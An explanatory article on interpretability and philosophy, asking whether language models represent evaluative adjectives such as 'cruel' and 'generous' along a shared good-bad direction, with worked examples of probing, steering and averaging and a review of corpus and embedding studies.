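# Whether one good-versus-bad direction underlies evaluative words in language models

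## Thin words, thick words and directions inside a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. To do this, it turns each word of the text into a long list of numbers and revises that list many times. Each list can serve as the coordinates of a point in space. Much research on the inner workings of models relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that properties of the text correspond to directions in that space.

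A model may have a direction that represents how good or bad something is, with the word "good" towards one end and "bad" towards the other. Calling someone generous or cruel also praises or condemns them, but it describes them too, since a generous person gives freely and a cruel one causes suffering. Do "generous" and "cruel" differ along the same direction as "good" and "bad"? If they do, is that difference all there is to their evaluation, or does the model also represent a goodness specific to generosity and a badness specific to cruelty?

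### Four kinds of adjective

Philosophers call words such as good, bad, right and wrong thin terms because they evaluate but describe little. Thick terms, such as cruel, generous and brave, do both. In *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, Baumgartner (2022) contrasts "Amy is honest", which praises Amy and describes her as truthful, with "Amy is good", which praises her without saying why. A thick word's descriptive content also limits where it applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that not every bad act is selfish, since a selfish act must put the agent ahead of other people to some degree.

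Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). R. M. Hare had already distinguished "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words in 1952. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he later equated these with thin and thick terms, respectively.

Some words have pleasant or unpleasant associations but don't praise or blame anyone. Most people would rather not be homeless, for example, but calling a man homeless does not express disapproval of him. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023) call such words value-associated in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, where they sorted 45 common adjectives into the classes below.

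| Kind of word | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | Evaluates, describes little | good, great, bad, awful |
| Thick | Evaluates and describes | generous, honest, delicious, cruel, rude, disgusting |
| Value-associated | Describes something people like or dislike | sunny, rich, homeless, broken |
| Descriptive | Describes only | wooden, narrow, yellow |

A crude measure of positive and negative cannot tell value-associated words from thick ones. Reuter and colleagues looked up their adjectives in SentiWords, a dictionary that scores words from −1 to +1. Sunny and honest both score +0.76, and moldy and rude both score −0.71. The dictionary records valence, meaning how positive or negative something is, whatever the kind of value. A direction inside a model could likewise track only valence, in which case honest would lie on it for the same reason as sunny.

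### Hidden states and how to find a direction in them

A model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a vector for each token, which researchers call the hidden state or the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons changes the result further (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*). The model predicts the next word from the hidden state of the last token.

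OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. The hidden state for the word "cruel" changes from layer to layer, and it also differs between "the king was cruel" and "the winter was cruel". Any direction is therefore specific to a model, a layer and a choice of position in the text.

Two numbers instead of 2,048 are enough to show the methods. Imagine a model that holds these hidden states for seven adjectives (the values are invented):

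| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | 0 |
| bad | −3 | 0 |
| generous | 2 | 4 |
| cruel | −2 | 1 |
| delicious | 2 | −10 |
| disgusting | −2 | −10 |
| wooden | 0 | 0 |

The first number represents praise or blame, and the second roughly represents what the word is about. A researcher would not know this beforehand and would have to work out the good-bad direction from the first six words.

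The simplest method, the difference of means, subtracts the average hidden state of the negative words from that of the positive words. Here the result is (4.67, 1), a nearly horizontal arrow tilted upwards by about 12 degrees. The tilt comes entirely from generous and cruel, which differ in the second number as well as the first. *Value Entanglement* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction on two sets of adjectives. Im and Li (2025) justify the method mathematically in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They prove that adding the mean difference to every negative example brings the examples closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector.

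A second method is to train a linear classifier, or probe. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and classifies the word as positive if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the classifications match the labels, and the resulting list of weights is a direction. For the six words, the probe that leaves the widest possible gap between the positive words and the negative words has a direction exactly along the horizontal. It gives the second number a weight of zero because the first number is enough to separate the two groups.

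A probe can also classify statements well without matching the direction the model uses. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a case in which a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. A probe for truth then turns away from the truth direction because this reduces interference from the other feature and sorts the statements better. Small samples are also a problem because with 2,048 weights and a few dozen examples, very many different probes reach a perfect score. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, therefore refits each probe on 200 random resamples of its training pairs and counts a direction as stable only if the refitted versions mostly agree with the original.

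The third method, principal component analysis, needs no labels. It finds the line along which a set of points spreads out most, called the first principal component. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines its valence axis this way, using the hidden states of 80 positive and negative words. The method works if valence is the largest difference among the words. It fails in the invented model because the food words sit so far from the rest that the first principal component runs almost exactly vertically and separates food from everything else.

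Applying the analysis to the differences within pairs (good minus bad, generous minus cruel, delicious minus disgusting) removes the gap between food and people, but the result then depends on whether the average difference is subtracted first. The component lies 11 degrees from the horizontal without this subtraction and 65 degrees with it. The average difference is what the researcher wants to find, and subtracting it leaves only the ways the pairs differ from one another. A principal component also has no sign, so the calculation doesn't show which end is good. The software package *EasySteer* (2025) determines this afterwards by checking which end is closer to the positive examples.

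The choice of method matters more in some cases than in others. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that the mean difference and the first principal component point in nearly the same direction for one list of film-review adjectives. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the same two methods across several traits and reports agreement between −0.54 and +0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. When two studies find different directions for goodness, the method is one of the first things to check.

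### Loading, cosine, ablation and steering

In the table, subtracting bad from good gives (6, 0). Dividing this difference by its length gives the direction from bad to good, u = (1, 0).

A vector's loading on u is the length of its projection onto that line, with a plus or minus sign. Generous has a loading of 2, and cruel has a loading of −2. A single word's loading depends on where the zero point is, so differences between words are safer to use. Generous minus cruel is (4, 3), which has a loading of 4.

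Cosine is the loading divided by the vector's length, so it measures agreement in direction regardless of length. The generous-cruel difference, (4, 3), has length 5, so its cosine with the good-bad direction, u, is 4/5, or 0.8. The square of the cosine, 0.64, is the shared fraction, so 64 per cent of the difference's squared length lies along u. The other 36 per cent belongs to the residual, (0, 3), which is left after subtracting the shared part.

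Both measurements leave the model unchanged, but ablation and steering change its hidden states while it runs, so that researchers can see whether its output changes too. Researchers ablate u by subtracting each hidden state's part along u. Good and bad both become (0, 0), so they are identical at this point in the model. Generous becomes (0, 4) and cruel becomes (0, 1), so they remain 3 apart. Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of u. Adding 4u to cruel moves it from (−2, 1) to (2, 1), which matches generous in its loading but not in its second number. If the model then wrote about a cruel man in admiring terms, that would be evidence that later layers respond to this direction.

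### Polarity directions and topic directions

Researchers use "moral direction" to mean more than one thing, which causes some apparent conflicts between their results. It can mean a polarity direction, which runs from the bad version of some material to the good version, or a topic direction, which runs from neutral material to material about a subject, whether that material is good or bad.

In the invented model, comparing polarity directions gives a very different result from comparing topic directions. The polarity direction for conduct, generous minus cruel, is (4, 3), and the one for food, delicious minus disgusting, is (4, 0). Their cosine is 0.8. The topic direction is the average of each pair minus the neutral word wooden, which is (0, 2.5) for conduct and (0, −10) for food. Their cosine is −1. Using the same seven words, one researcher could correctly report that moral and culinary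 words largely share a direction, and another could correctly report that they point opposite ways.

*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) drew this distinction before current models existed, using word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. It separated moral relevance (whether something is a moral matter at all) from moral polarity (whether it is seen as right or wrong). Its relevance measure, however, mixes topic with feeling. The examples of morally irrelevant words were those that people rate as most neutral in feeling, so the measure separates emotionally charged words from flat ones as well as moral words from non-moral ones. Dessert, the paper's own example of something pleasant with no moral weight, therefore fits neither group well.

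Recent studies differ in whether they measure topic, polarity or both. Reblitz-Richardson trains probes to separate sentences about a moral concern, such as care and harm, from matched neutral sentences, and so obtains topic directions. Liga and colleagues build minimal pairs of phrases that differ only in polarity, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) subtracts neutral examples from positive ones, which mixes polarity with topic. In the table, this would be generous minus wooden, or (2, 4), which is part praise and part subject matter.

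Another weakness of topic directions is that they depend on the neutral material. If two unrelated hidden states A and B and a neutral one N all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another, the directions A − N and B − N have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract N. Reblitz-Richardson demonstrates the effect with probes for six non-moral properties. The average cosine between probes was 0.013 when each had its own matched neutral sentences, and 0.53 when six such probes shared one set of 40 neutral statements.

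The choice of neutral material can hide a similarity between two directions as well as create one. *The Pain Axis* (2026) compares a direction for pain with one for negative emotion. Their cosine similarity is 0.77 when both are measured from a common neutral baseline, but 0.14 when both are measured from the average of the comparison sentences, which include fear and negative emotion. Subtracting that average removes much of what unpleasant states have in common. Both figures are valid, but a reader would infer a common axis of unpleasantness only from the first. A good-minus-bad difference needs no neutral baseline, so it avoids this problem as long as no two pairs share a word.

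### Three claims about a shared axis

"Thick words lie on the good-bad axis" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest is the loading claim, that thick words have some loading on an axis they share with thin ones. This is true in the invented model, because generous and cruel lie 4 apart along u. In a real model, even a small cosine could support it. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so a cosine of 0.2 would be about nine times what chance produces. Chance is a lenient standard, because hidden states do not spread evenly in all directions, and a comparison with descriptive words would be stricter. But a cosine of 0.2 means a shared fraction of only 0.04, so 96 per cent of the difference lies in other directions.

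The stronger containment claim is that the shared axis contains all the evaluation in thick words, and whatever lies off it is description. Geometry alone cannot settle this. The residual of generous minus cruel is (0, 3), which could reflect only the fact that generous people give things away and cruel people hurt others, or it could reflect an evaluation specific to generosity and cruelty. A low shared fraction is therefore compatible with containment, because thick words describe a great deal, and a high one does not prove it, because the small remainder might still be evaluative. (Philosophers dispute whether the evaluation and the description in a thick word can be separated at all.) A fair test has to hold the description fixed while the evaluation varies, or the reverse, and ordinary lists of adjectives do neither.

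The use claim is that the model draws on the shared axis when it judges a person or an act. Suppose two models have the hidden states in the table but different later layers. In the first, the verdict is the first number, so generous gets 2 and cruel gets −2, and ablating u changes both to 0. In the second, the verdict is the second number minus 2.5, so generous gets 1.5 and cruel gets −1.5, and ablating u changes neither. The two models have the same loadings and cosines, so only the ablation distinguishes them. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) raises this issue for valence, examining how far a dimension that researchers have labelled "valence" functions as valence in the model. Marks and Tegmark similarly observe that probes can separate true from false statements about equally well yet differ in how strongly their directions affect the model's output.

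Steering can push a hidden state to a place that ordinary text never reaches, as Tigges and colleagues caution, and the model's response there may be weak evidence of how it normally processes text. Successful steering also doesn't show that the chosen direction is the only one that works. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, two sentiment vectors pointing in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) had statistically equivalent effects on a Llama model's output. That might mean that many directions lead to the same behaviour, or only that neither vector changed the output very much.

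## Four ways a model could arrange evaluation, and what theories of thick words predict

Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether the evaluation in a word like "cruel" is a separate part of its meaning. Applied to a model's hidden states, their positions suggest different ways the model could arrange evaluation. Some of their arguments also explain why the obvious measurements are weaker evidence than they seem.

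### Description plus approval or disapproval

Separabilists think that a thick term combines a description with an evaluation, and that the two can in principle be separated. Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare held an early version of this view. As *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* summarises it, someone who applies a thick moral word to something says that it has certain purely descriptive qualities, and approves or disapproves of it because of them. Thick words with different descriptions can all express the same general attitude of approval.

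This is easy to believe about words like tidy and industrious, which Hare and Simon Blackburn both used as examples and which Kirchin (2017) discusses in *Thick Evaluation*. Keeping an office impeccably tidy may help someone's work, while insisting on the same standard at home infuriates the family, so the attitude can change even though the description stays the same.

Blackburn also invented a word to show how the two parts could come together. He imagines a society that doesn't mind fatness, where some teenagers begin to say "fat" with a sneer, which he writes as fat↓. If the habit spread, the group would have a new term of contempt, and anyone could still see that it consisted of a description and a tone of voice. Blackburn thinks that moral criticism depends on separating the two. In his view, calling women cute is wrong because it responds with admiration to an infantile, unthreatening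 appearance, and a critic who treats cuteness as one indivisible quality can't make that objection.

### McDowell's disentangling argument and a reply to it

John McDowell argued in 1981 that thick terms cannot generally be separated into a description and an evaluation, as fat↓ can. He was arguing against non-cognitivists such as Hare, who think moral judgements express attitudes, not beliefs. According to Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, non-cognitivists hold that thick concepts have a descriptive shape, so people could master that shape without the evaluation.

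McDowell argued that cruel doesn't consist of a description with a disapproving attitude on top, because no description settles which acts are cruel. If one did, an outsider with no idea why people mind cruelty could learn it and apply the word correctly to new cases, which McDowell thought impossible. Bernard Williams agreed. He wrote that an anthropologist who wants to predict how a community will use the word chaste must at least grasp its evaluative point in imagination.

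Kirchin illustrates the outsider's difficulty with a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it may be cruel, but it may be kind if the chocolate could harm the child's teeth. If someone has just hurt the child's feelings, sharing may be kinder even with the risk to the teeth. A list of the features that made past acts kind could fail on the next act, because any new feature may reverse the answer. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of evaluative concepts, meaning that kind acts share no pattern that someone could pick out in purely non-evaluative terms.

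Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, grant that nobody can work out what a thick word such as "just" applies to without some evaluation, but deny that this rules out separate descriptive and evaluative parts. McDowell assumed that the descriptive part would have to determine by itself what the word applies to. That is true of a slur such as "Kraut", which picks out Germans and adds contempt, but it need not be true of "just" when applied to a distribution of goods. On their analysis, a just distribution is good and has certain features as a distribution that make any distribution with them good. The word doesn't specify those features, so an egalitarian who thinks the relevant one is equality and someone who thinks it is reward in proportion to merit are disagreeing about a single concept. An outsider who knows that the word applies only to distributions can't predict which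 ones a community will call just without learning which features its members think good, even though the analysis uses only the thin term "good" and some description.

For many virtues, they include a second evaluation in the description. A courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm. We have to know which aims are good before we can tell which acts might be courageous. Blackburn has moved toward a similar view. In a 2013 passage that Kirchin quotes, Blackburn finds two metaphorical "vectors or dimensions" in pig-headed, one for being firm and the other for being too firm. People who disagree about how much firmness is too much will disagree about who is pig-headed.

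The reply succeeds against the argument as philosophers usually state it. McDowell shows at most that description alone doesn't fix what a thick word applies to, which a separabilist can accept. Kirchin, who is not a separabilist, also thinks the argument is not fully successful, but he doubts that anyone could tell which descriptions matter to a concept like kindness by adding thin evaluations to them one at a time. A language model that uses "cruel" correctly is not a counterexample to McDowell, because it learned the word from people who mind cruelty and so is not the outsider in his argument.

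### Thick words as specific evaluations

On Kirchin's own view, cruel is just as evaluative as bad, only more specific. He is wary even of saying, as non-separabilists often do, that description and evaluation are intertwined, because that implies there were two things to begin with. He finds a similar idea in Gilbert Ryle's work, where reflecting, meditating and daydreaming are all kinds of thinking but don't share an isolated core of thinking to which each adds something different.

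Kirchin and Jonathan Dancy also think a single thick concept can count in favour of something in one context and against it in another. Elegance improves many poems but can ruin one that needs raw, jerky language. Kirchin would say that one concept unites a range of positive, negative and neutral evaluations, whereas Blackburn would say that one description is combined with two different attitudes. Both accounts are consistent with a model's hidden state for "elegant" shifting along a good-bad direction between the two kinds of poem, so finding that shift would not show which account is right.

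Other philosophers, including Graham Oddie and Christine Tappolet according to Kirchin, think thick concepts stand to goodness as red stands to colour. Defining human beings as rational animals names a general kind and adds a distinguishing feature. Red can't be defined this way, because nothing distinguishes it from other colours except being red. Kindness would likewise be a specific form of goodness, with no separate feature that turns goodness into kindness. Kirchin rejects the comparison because everything red is coloured, so everything honest would have to be good, which leaves no room for honesty that makes things worse. Colours also exclude one another in a way that virtues don't, since an act can be both brave and generous but nothing can be both red and blue all over.

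### Evaluation that is not part of the meaning

Pekka Väyrynen thinks that thick terms normally convey an evaluation that isn't part of their meaning. His evidence includes words whose associated values some speakers reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who see nothing good in sexual restraint are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", but are also reluctant to deny it or to ask whether it's true. Denying or asking doesn't assert that she is chaste, so the praise seems to belong to the background of the conversation. On Väyrynen's account, it is common knowledge that most people who use the word accept the values that go with it, and hearers take those values for granted unless someone objects.

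Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested whether a speaker can use a thick word and then take back its evaluation. They analysed answers from 779 people, who rated how far a speaker was contradicting herself on a scale from 1 to 9. One sentence, for example, called Amy rude and then denied saying anything negative about her. Across six positive and six negative thick words, such sentences averaged 6.6 when the word described behaviour and 6.7 when it described character. Denying part of a word's literal meaning, as in calling something a couch but not a piece of furniture, scored 7.3. Withdrawing something merely suggested, as in saying that Zoe ate some of the cookies and adding that this doesn't mean she left any, scored about 3.

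The result is strong evidence against the idea that "rude" only suggests disapproval, as "some" suggests "not all". It is much weaker evidence against Väyrynen's view, which also predicts that a blunt denial will sound wrong. The evidence for his view comes from less direct cases, such as describing Isolde as chaste "whether or not this is a good thing", and the experiment didn't include any.

The experiment also found that the evaluation is harder to take back from negative words than from positive ones. Participants rated taking back the criticism in words like cruel and rude about as contradictory as denying that a couch is furniture, with averages of 7.3 for behaviour and 7.2 for character. For positive words such as generous and honest, the averages were 6.0 and 6.2. Willemsen and Reuter suggest this is because people can easily imagine someone being too honest, but not someone being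 cruel to the right degree, though they note that this explains the ratings for behaviour better than those for character. If the difference carries over to models, generous and cruel aren't symmetrical, and subtracting one from the other mixes a firmly attached evaluation with a looser one.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a researcher could keep a thick word's descriptive meaning fixed and change only whether it praises or condemns. The resulting change in the model's hidden state would be that word's evaluative difference. The model could arrange these differences in at least four ways.

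| Arrangement | Evaluative differences of different words | Nearest philosophical idea |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | All lie along the same good-bad direction | A general approval or disapproval joined to a description (Hare, Blackburn) |
| One axis plus a separate part for each word | Each has a part along the good-bad direction and a part that no other word shares | A general evaluation together with one specific to the word |
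| Several correlated axes | Related words share an axis, and the axes point in roughly similar directions | Thick concepts as specific forms of goodness |
| No common axis | Point in unrelated directions | Ryle's point about thinking, applied to evaluation |

The matches in the last column are loose. Allan Gibbard is a separabilist about "lewd", but he analyzes the attitude involved as a special feeling of shock and censure that goes with finding something lewd, so a separabilist like him could expect an evaluative part that belongs to "lewd" alone. Kirchin, who rejects separabilism, accepts that people use bare concepts of pro and con all the time. He could accept a model with one good-bad axis without concluding that thick concepts have parts.

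The two middle arrangements are also hard to tell apart. If every evaluative difference has a cosine of 0.5 with every other, one can describe them equally well as separate but correlated axes, or as sharing a common axis that accounts for half of each difference's squared length, with the other half specific to the word. Only an uneven pattern would favour several axes, for example if generous were closer to kind than to brave.

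Taken strictly, none of these theories predicts anything about geometry. As Kirchin points out, separabilists claim only that one can distinguish a word's descriptive and evaluative parts on reflection, not that speakers notice two parts. They needn't hold that a brain or a model stores the parts separately. The disentangling argument is about whether some non-evaluative description could apply to the same things as the word, and Väyrynen's view is about what belongs to a word's meaning. Since a model learns from how people use words, and people regularly use "chaste" to praise, the model might place it towards the good end of an axis whether or not the praise is part of the meaning.

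Any vector is the sum of a part along a chosen axis and a part at right angles to it, so splitting a thick word's vector this way does not prove that the word's evaluation is separable from its description.

### Why averages agree when single words do not

The difference-of-means method finds a direction by averaging over many pairs of words or texts. This can make a shared axis look much stronger than it is in any single pair, and a short calculation shows by how much.

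Scale each good-minus-bad difference to a length of 1. Let u be the direction that all the differences have in common, and let p be the shared fraction, the part of each difference's squared length that lies along u. The first difference is then

d₁ = √p · u + √(1 − p) · r₁

where r₁ is the direction of its residual, at right angles to u. The second difference, d₂, is the same except that it has its own residual direction, r₂. If the residuals are independent of each other, r₁ and r₂ will be very nearly perpendicular in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Multiplying d₁ by d₂ leaves only the product of the common parts, √p × √p, so two single differences have a cosine of p.

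Now average the differences of n pairs. The common part is the same in every pair, so it keeps its squared length of p. The residuals point in different directions and largely cancel, which reduces their squared length from 1 − p to (1 − p)/n. The average therefore has a squared length of p + (1 − p)/n. A second average, over n other pairs, has the same squared length, and multiplying the two averages again leaves p. Dividing by their lengths gives

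cosine of two averages = p / (p + (1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.2 and n = 40, this is 0.2/0.22, or 0.91. Two sets of 40 pairs would agree closely even though four-fifths of the squared length of each difference lay off the common direction.

| Shared fraction of each pair | Cosine of two single pairs | Averages of 10 pairs | Averages of 40 pairs | Averages of 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
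| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with extra questions. It can also be used in reverse, to estimate the shared fraction of a single pair from the cosine between two averages. If two averages of 40 pairs each have a cosine of 0.5, the shared fraction of a single pair is only about 0.024.

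Averages over many words don't help decide between the first two arrangements. If "generous" has an evaluative part that no other word shares, averaging it with 39 other words removes that part along with everything else specific to the word.

Averages can still reveal several axes, however, because what a group of words has in common does not cancel when the group is averaged. Suppose moral pairs share an extra tenth of their squared length, and food pairs share a different tenth. With p = 0.2 and 40 pairs in each group, the cosine between the moral average and the food average falls from 0.91 to 0.63, and adding more pairs could never raise it above two-thirds. Each extra tenth might be a distinct kind of evaluation, or it might only reflect the group's subject matter.

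The formula depends on the pairs having only u in common, but u may include more than evaluation. If the positive words in a list were consistently more frequent than the negative ones, and the model's hidden states reflected frequency, averaging would not remove that difference, and it would become part of u.

### What a residual may contain

In the invented model, the residual of generous minus cruel could be description or evaluation, and we couldn't tell which from geometry alone. Better-matched words reduce this ambiguity but don't remove it. Courageous and reckless people both take risks, and resolute and pig-headed people both stand firm, so these pairs differ less in description than generous and cruel do. They still differ, because a reckless person takes risks that aren't worth taking and a pig-headed person stands firm despite good reasons to yield. If Elstein and Hurka are right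 about courage, the description includes an evaluation of the person's aims. A residual that encoded whether a risk was worth taking would then be hard to label as either description or evaluation.

A researcher could instead keep the word the same and change the attitude, comparing "tidy" in praise of an office with "tidy" in a complaint about life at home. But the model's hidden state for the word includes information from earlier in the sentence, so the residual might reflect only the difference between offices and homes.

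Testing the residual on other sentences is more informative. If it also separated plain reports of giving from plain reports of keeping, that would suggest it is descriptive. This wouldn't be conclusive, because most readers approve of giving even when the writer doesn't praise it. If the residual changed with praise and blame while the conduct stayed the same, that would suggest an evaluation specific to generosity. Telling these apart requires varying conduct and verdict independently, which takes at least four words rather than two.

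On Kirchin's view, even that comparison rests on a mistake. If "generous" is evaluative through and through, its meaning has no purely descriptive part for a residual to represent. Measurements of hidden states can't easily refute this view, because researchers have to decide which differences count as descriptive before they measure.

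## Evidence from single words

A language model learns what words mean from how people use them, so anything it represents about evaluation must be reflected in ordinary usage. English speakers use thick and thin adjectives differently from words that are merely pleasant or unpleasant, but studies of language models have mostly measured pleasantness.

### "Truly honest" and "truly sunny"

"Truly" sounds natural before "honest" but slightly odd before "sunny". To turn this difference into a score, Reuter and colleagues counted how often "truly" or "really" came directly before each of their 45 adjectives in a large corpus of American English. Out of every thousand uses of "courageous", 2.74 follow "truly" and 4.22 follow "really". The averages across the 45 adjectives are 0.84 and 5.6, so "courageous" has 3.28 times the average for "truly" and 0.75 times the average for "really". Its score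 is the mean of these, 2.02. Dividing by the averages keeps "really" from dominating the score just because it is much more common.

| Kind of word | Average strength of sentiment (0 to 1) | Average "truly/really" score | Uses with "very", per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 0.63 | 2.31 | 11 |
| Thick | 0.56 | 1.37 | 22 |
| Value-associated | 0.49 | 0.25 | 9 |
| Descriptive | 0.06 | 0.22 | 14 |

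Value-associated words resemble thick words in sentiment, but they resemble descriptive words in their scores for "truly" and "really". For example, sunny and honest have the same sentiment in the dictionary, but sunny scores 0.20 for "truly" and "really" while honest scores 1.14. Differences in how readily adjectives come in degrees can't explain this pattern, because people put "very" before descriptive words about as often as before thin ones (last column).

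A classifier that used only this score correctly labelled 39 of 43 adjectives (90.7 per cent) as evaluative or non-evaluative. Calling every word evaluative would have been right 55.8 per cent of the time. Reuter and colleagues left out "awful" and "disgusting", whose scores were far above the rest. The classifier got "cruel", "friendly", "rich" and "loud" wrong. The dividing line fell between "cruel", at 0.56, and "rich", at 0.57, so "rich" was classed as evaluative and "cruel" was not. "Generous", at 0.63, was only just above the line.

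Reuter and colleagues suggest that moral thick words score lower than thin ones because they describe more, which makes their evaluation subtler. "Really" and "truly" also have non-evaluative uses. For example, "truly rich" can distinguish a billionaire from a millionaire without praising the billionaire.

The score is better evidence about classes of words than about any one word. Reuter and colleagues applied the classifier to some disputed adjectives. It gave *happy* a probability of nearly 100 per cent of being evaluative, although calling someone happy doesn't normally praise them, and gave *lewd*, a standard example of a thick term, a probability of 8 per cent. The order of individual words also depends on the source. *Generous* scored below *honest* and *stupid* in the main corpus but above both in a small check on Reddit, where all three still scored well above *empty* and *short*.

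The score also does not separate thin words from thick ones. "Courageous" scores higher than "good" (1.72), and a finer-grained classifier mostly misclassified thin words as non-moral thick ones such as "boring" and "beautiful".

### The company adjectives keep

People tend to join adjectives of similar sentiment with "and", so the adjectives paired with a word might show whether that word is evaluative. Baumgartner tested this on 18,301 Reddit sentences, each of which paired one of 45 listed adjectives with any other adjective. A classifier used the other adjective's sentiment, and whether the phrase described something alive, to predict whether the listed adjective was evaluative.

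The classifier was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.8 per cent for always guessing the more common class. It correctly labelled 74 per cent of the evaluative uses but only 48 per cent of the others. Value-associated words caused many of the errors. The classifier distinguished moral thick words from descriptive ones with 68 per cent accuracy and from value-associated ones with 59 per cent, against a guessing baseline of 51 per cent in both cases. For thin against value-associated words, its accuracy was 64 per cent against a baseline of 62 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

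The words an adjective is paired with are a weak clue to whether it evaluates someone. For example, a person might write "homeless and hungry" in a sympathetic post about a neighbour. Both words have negative valence, but neither blames the neighbour. A method that relies on sentiment will still treat the phrase much like "selfish and cruel", which criticises someone's character.

A model has the information to do better, since its training text contains the "truly" pattern as well as the sentiment of neighbouring words. One could easily start testing whether a model uses that information to separate praise from pleasantness by comparing where its good-versus-bad direction places individual words. If the direction put "honest" far above "sunny", and "rude" far below "moldy", it would be tracking more than valence. None of the model studies below makes this comparison.

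### Semantic scales in embedding matrices

Before its first layer, a model looks up each token's fixed starting vector in a table called the embedding matrix. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compared these vectors with people's ratings of 301 words on 28 scales, including bad–good, kind–cruel, foolish–wise and soft–hard. Rating words on pairs of opposites goes back to Charles Osgood's work in the 1950s.

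The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, and about 24 people rated each word on each scale. In a principal component analysis of those ratings, the first component was closest to the bad–good and sick–healthy scales. Fraud and thief were at one extreme, and graceful and peace at the other. The second component ran roughly from weakness to power and the third from stillness to motion, much as Osgood had found.

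For the models, Kozlowski and colleagues built each of the 28 scales from ten pairs of antonyms. They subtracted one vector from the other within each pair, scaled the differences to the same length and averaged them to get a direction. They then scored each of the 301 words on each scale by calculating the cosine between the word's vector and that direction. The scores agreed fairly well with the human ratings, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the scale.

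In all three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 that they analysed, bad–good had the highest loading on the first component of these scores. The second component ran from blank and bland to colourful and savoury and, unlike the second component in the survey, had little to do with power. The third separated calm, slow words from excited, fast ones. Together, the three components accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variance, compared with about 11 per cent if the 28 scales had been unrelated. The first three components of the survey ratings accounted for a larger share.

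This is the nearest thing in the model results to a comparison of thin and thick words. The thin scale, bad–good, lies closest to what the scales have in common, and kind–cruel lies somewhat further away. But the percentages describe the 28 scores, not the embeddings. Each score keeps only the part of a word's vector that lies along one chosen scale, so the analysis omits anything about the word that the 28 scales don't capture. The result also depends on which scales the researchers chose. Several have an obviously better end, and a set made up mostly of physical opposites would probably have produced a smaller evaluative component.

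The cosines between the scale directions are more informative about geometry. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs of scales had a cosine below 0.05, and many others had one between 0.1 and 0.3. Even a cosine of 0.3 means a shared fraction of only 0.09. Each direction is also an average of ten antonym pairs, so the cosine between single pairs from two different scales would typically be even lower. Overlap of this size is compatible with the loading claim, that thick words have some loading on a shared axis, but it also allows much of each direction to be specific to its scale.

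Scales whose ratings were correlated in the survey also tended to have similar directions in the model, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two sets of figures. Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, which removes correlations between the dimensions of the space. Whitening reduced the match between the model's scores and the human ratings by about 20 per cent on average, which suggests that the overlap between directions reflects some of what people mean by the words.

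They also tested whether moving a word along one scale moves it along others. For example, they asked the model whether it associated "winter" more with kind or with cruel, and recorded the probability of each answer. Then they pushed the vector for "winter" towards beautiful, by 35 per cent of its length, and asked again. The model became more likely to answer "kind".

Across all pairs of scales, the side effect grew with the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs, and it was weaker in the larger models. Part of this is arithmetic, since a push of 35 per cent along one direction is also a push of about 10 per cent along another if their cosine is 0.3. In the experiment, the model's answers also shifted accordingly. This is modest evidence that the model uses what the scales share, because the question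 was about associations, and an association between winter and kindness does not require a judgement that either is good.

### Valence ratings for 44,728 words

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used emotions to study single words. They started with 211,225 texts labeled with emotions such as joy, anger and grief. For each of 27 emotions, they averaged the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B over the texts with only that label and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They also asked the model to rate how pleasant each emotion was, and found the direction along which the 27 vectors best reproduced those ratings. Using human ratings instead gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.90 at every layer.

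Sun and colleagues then measured where 44,728 English words fell along this valence direction and compared the positions with people's ratings of the same words. The correlation peaked at 0.71, in the sixth layer. For a second direction, representing arousal (how calm or activated an emotion is), the correlation reached only 0.23. They explain that arousal depends on the situation, which is missing when a word appears alone, whereas much of a word's valence belongs to the word itself.

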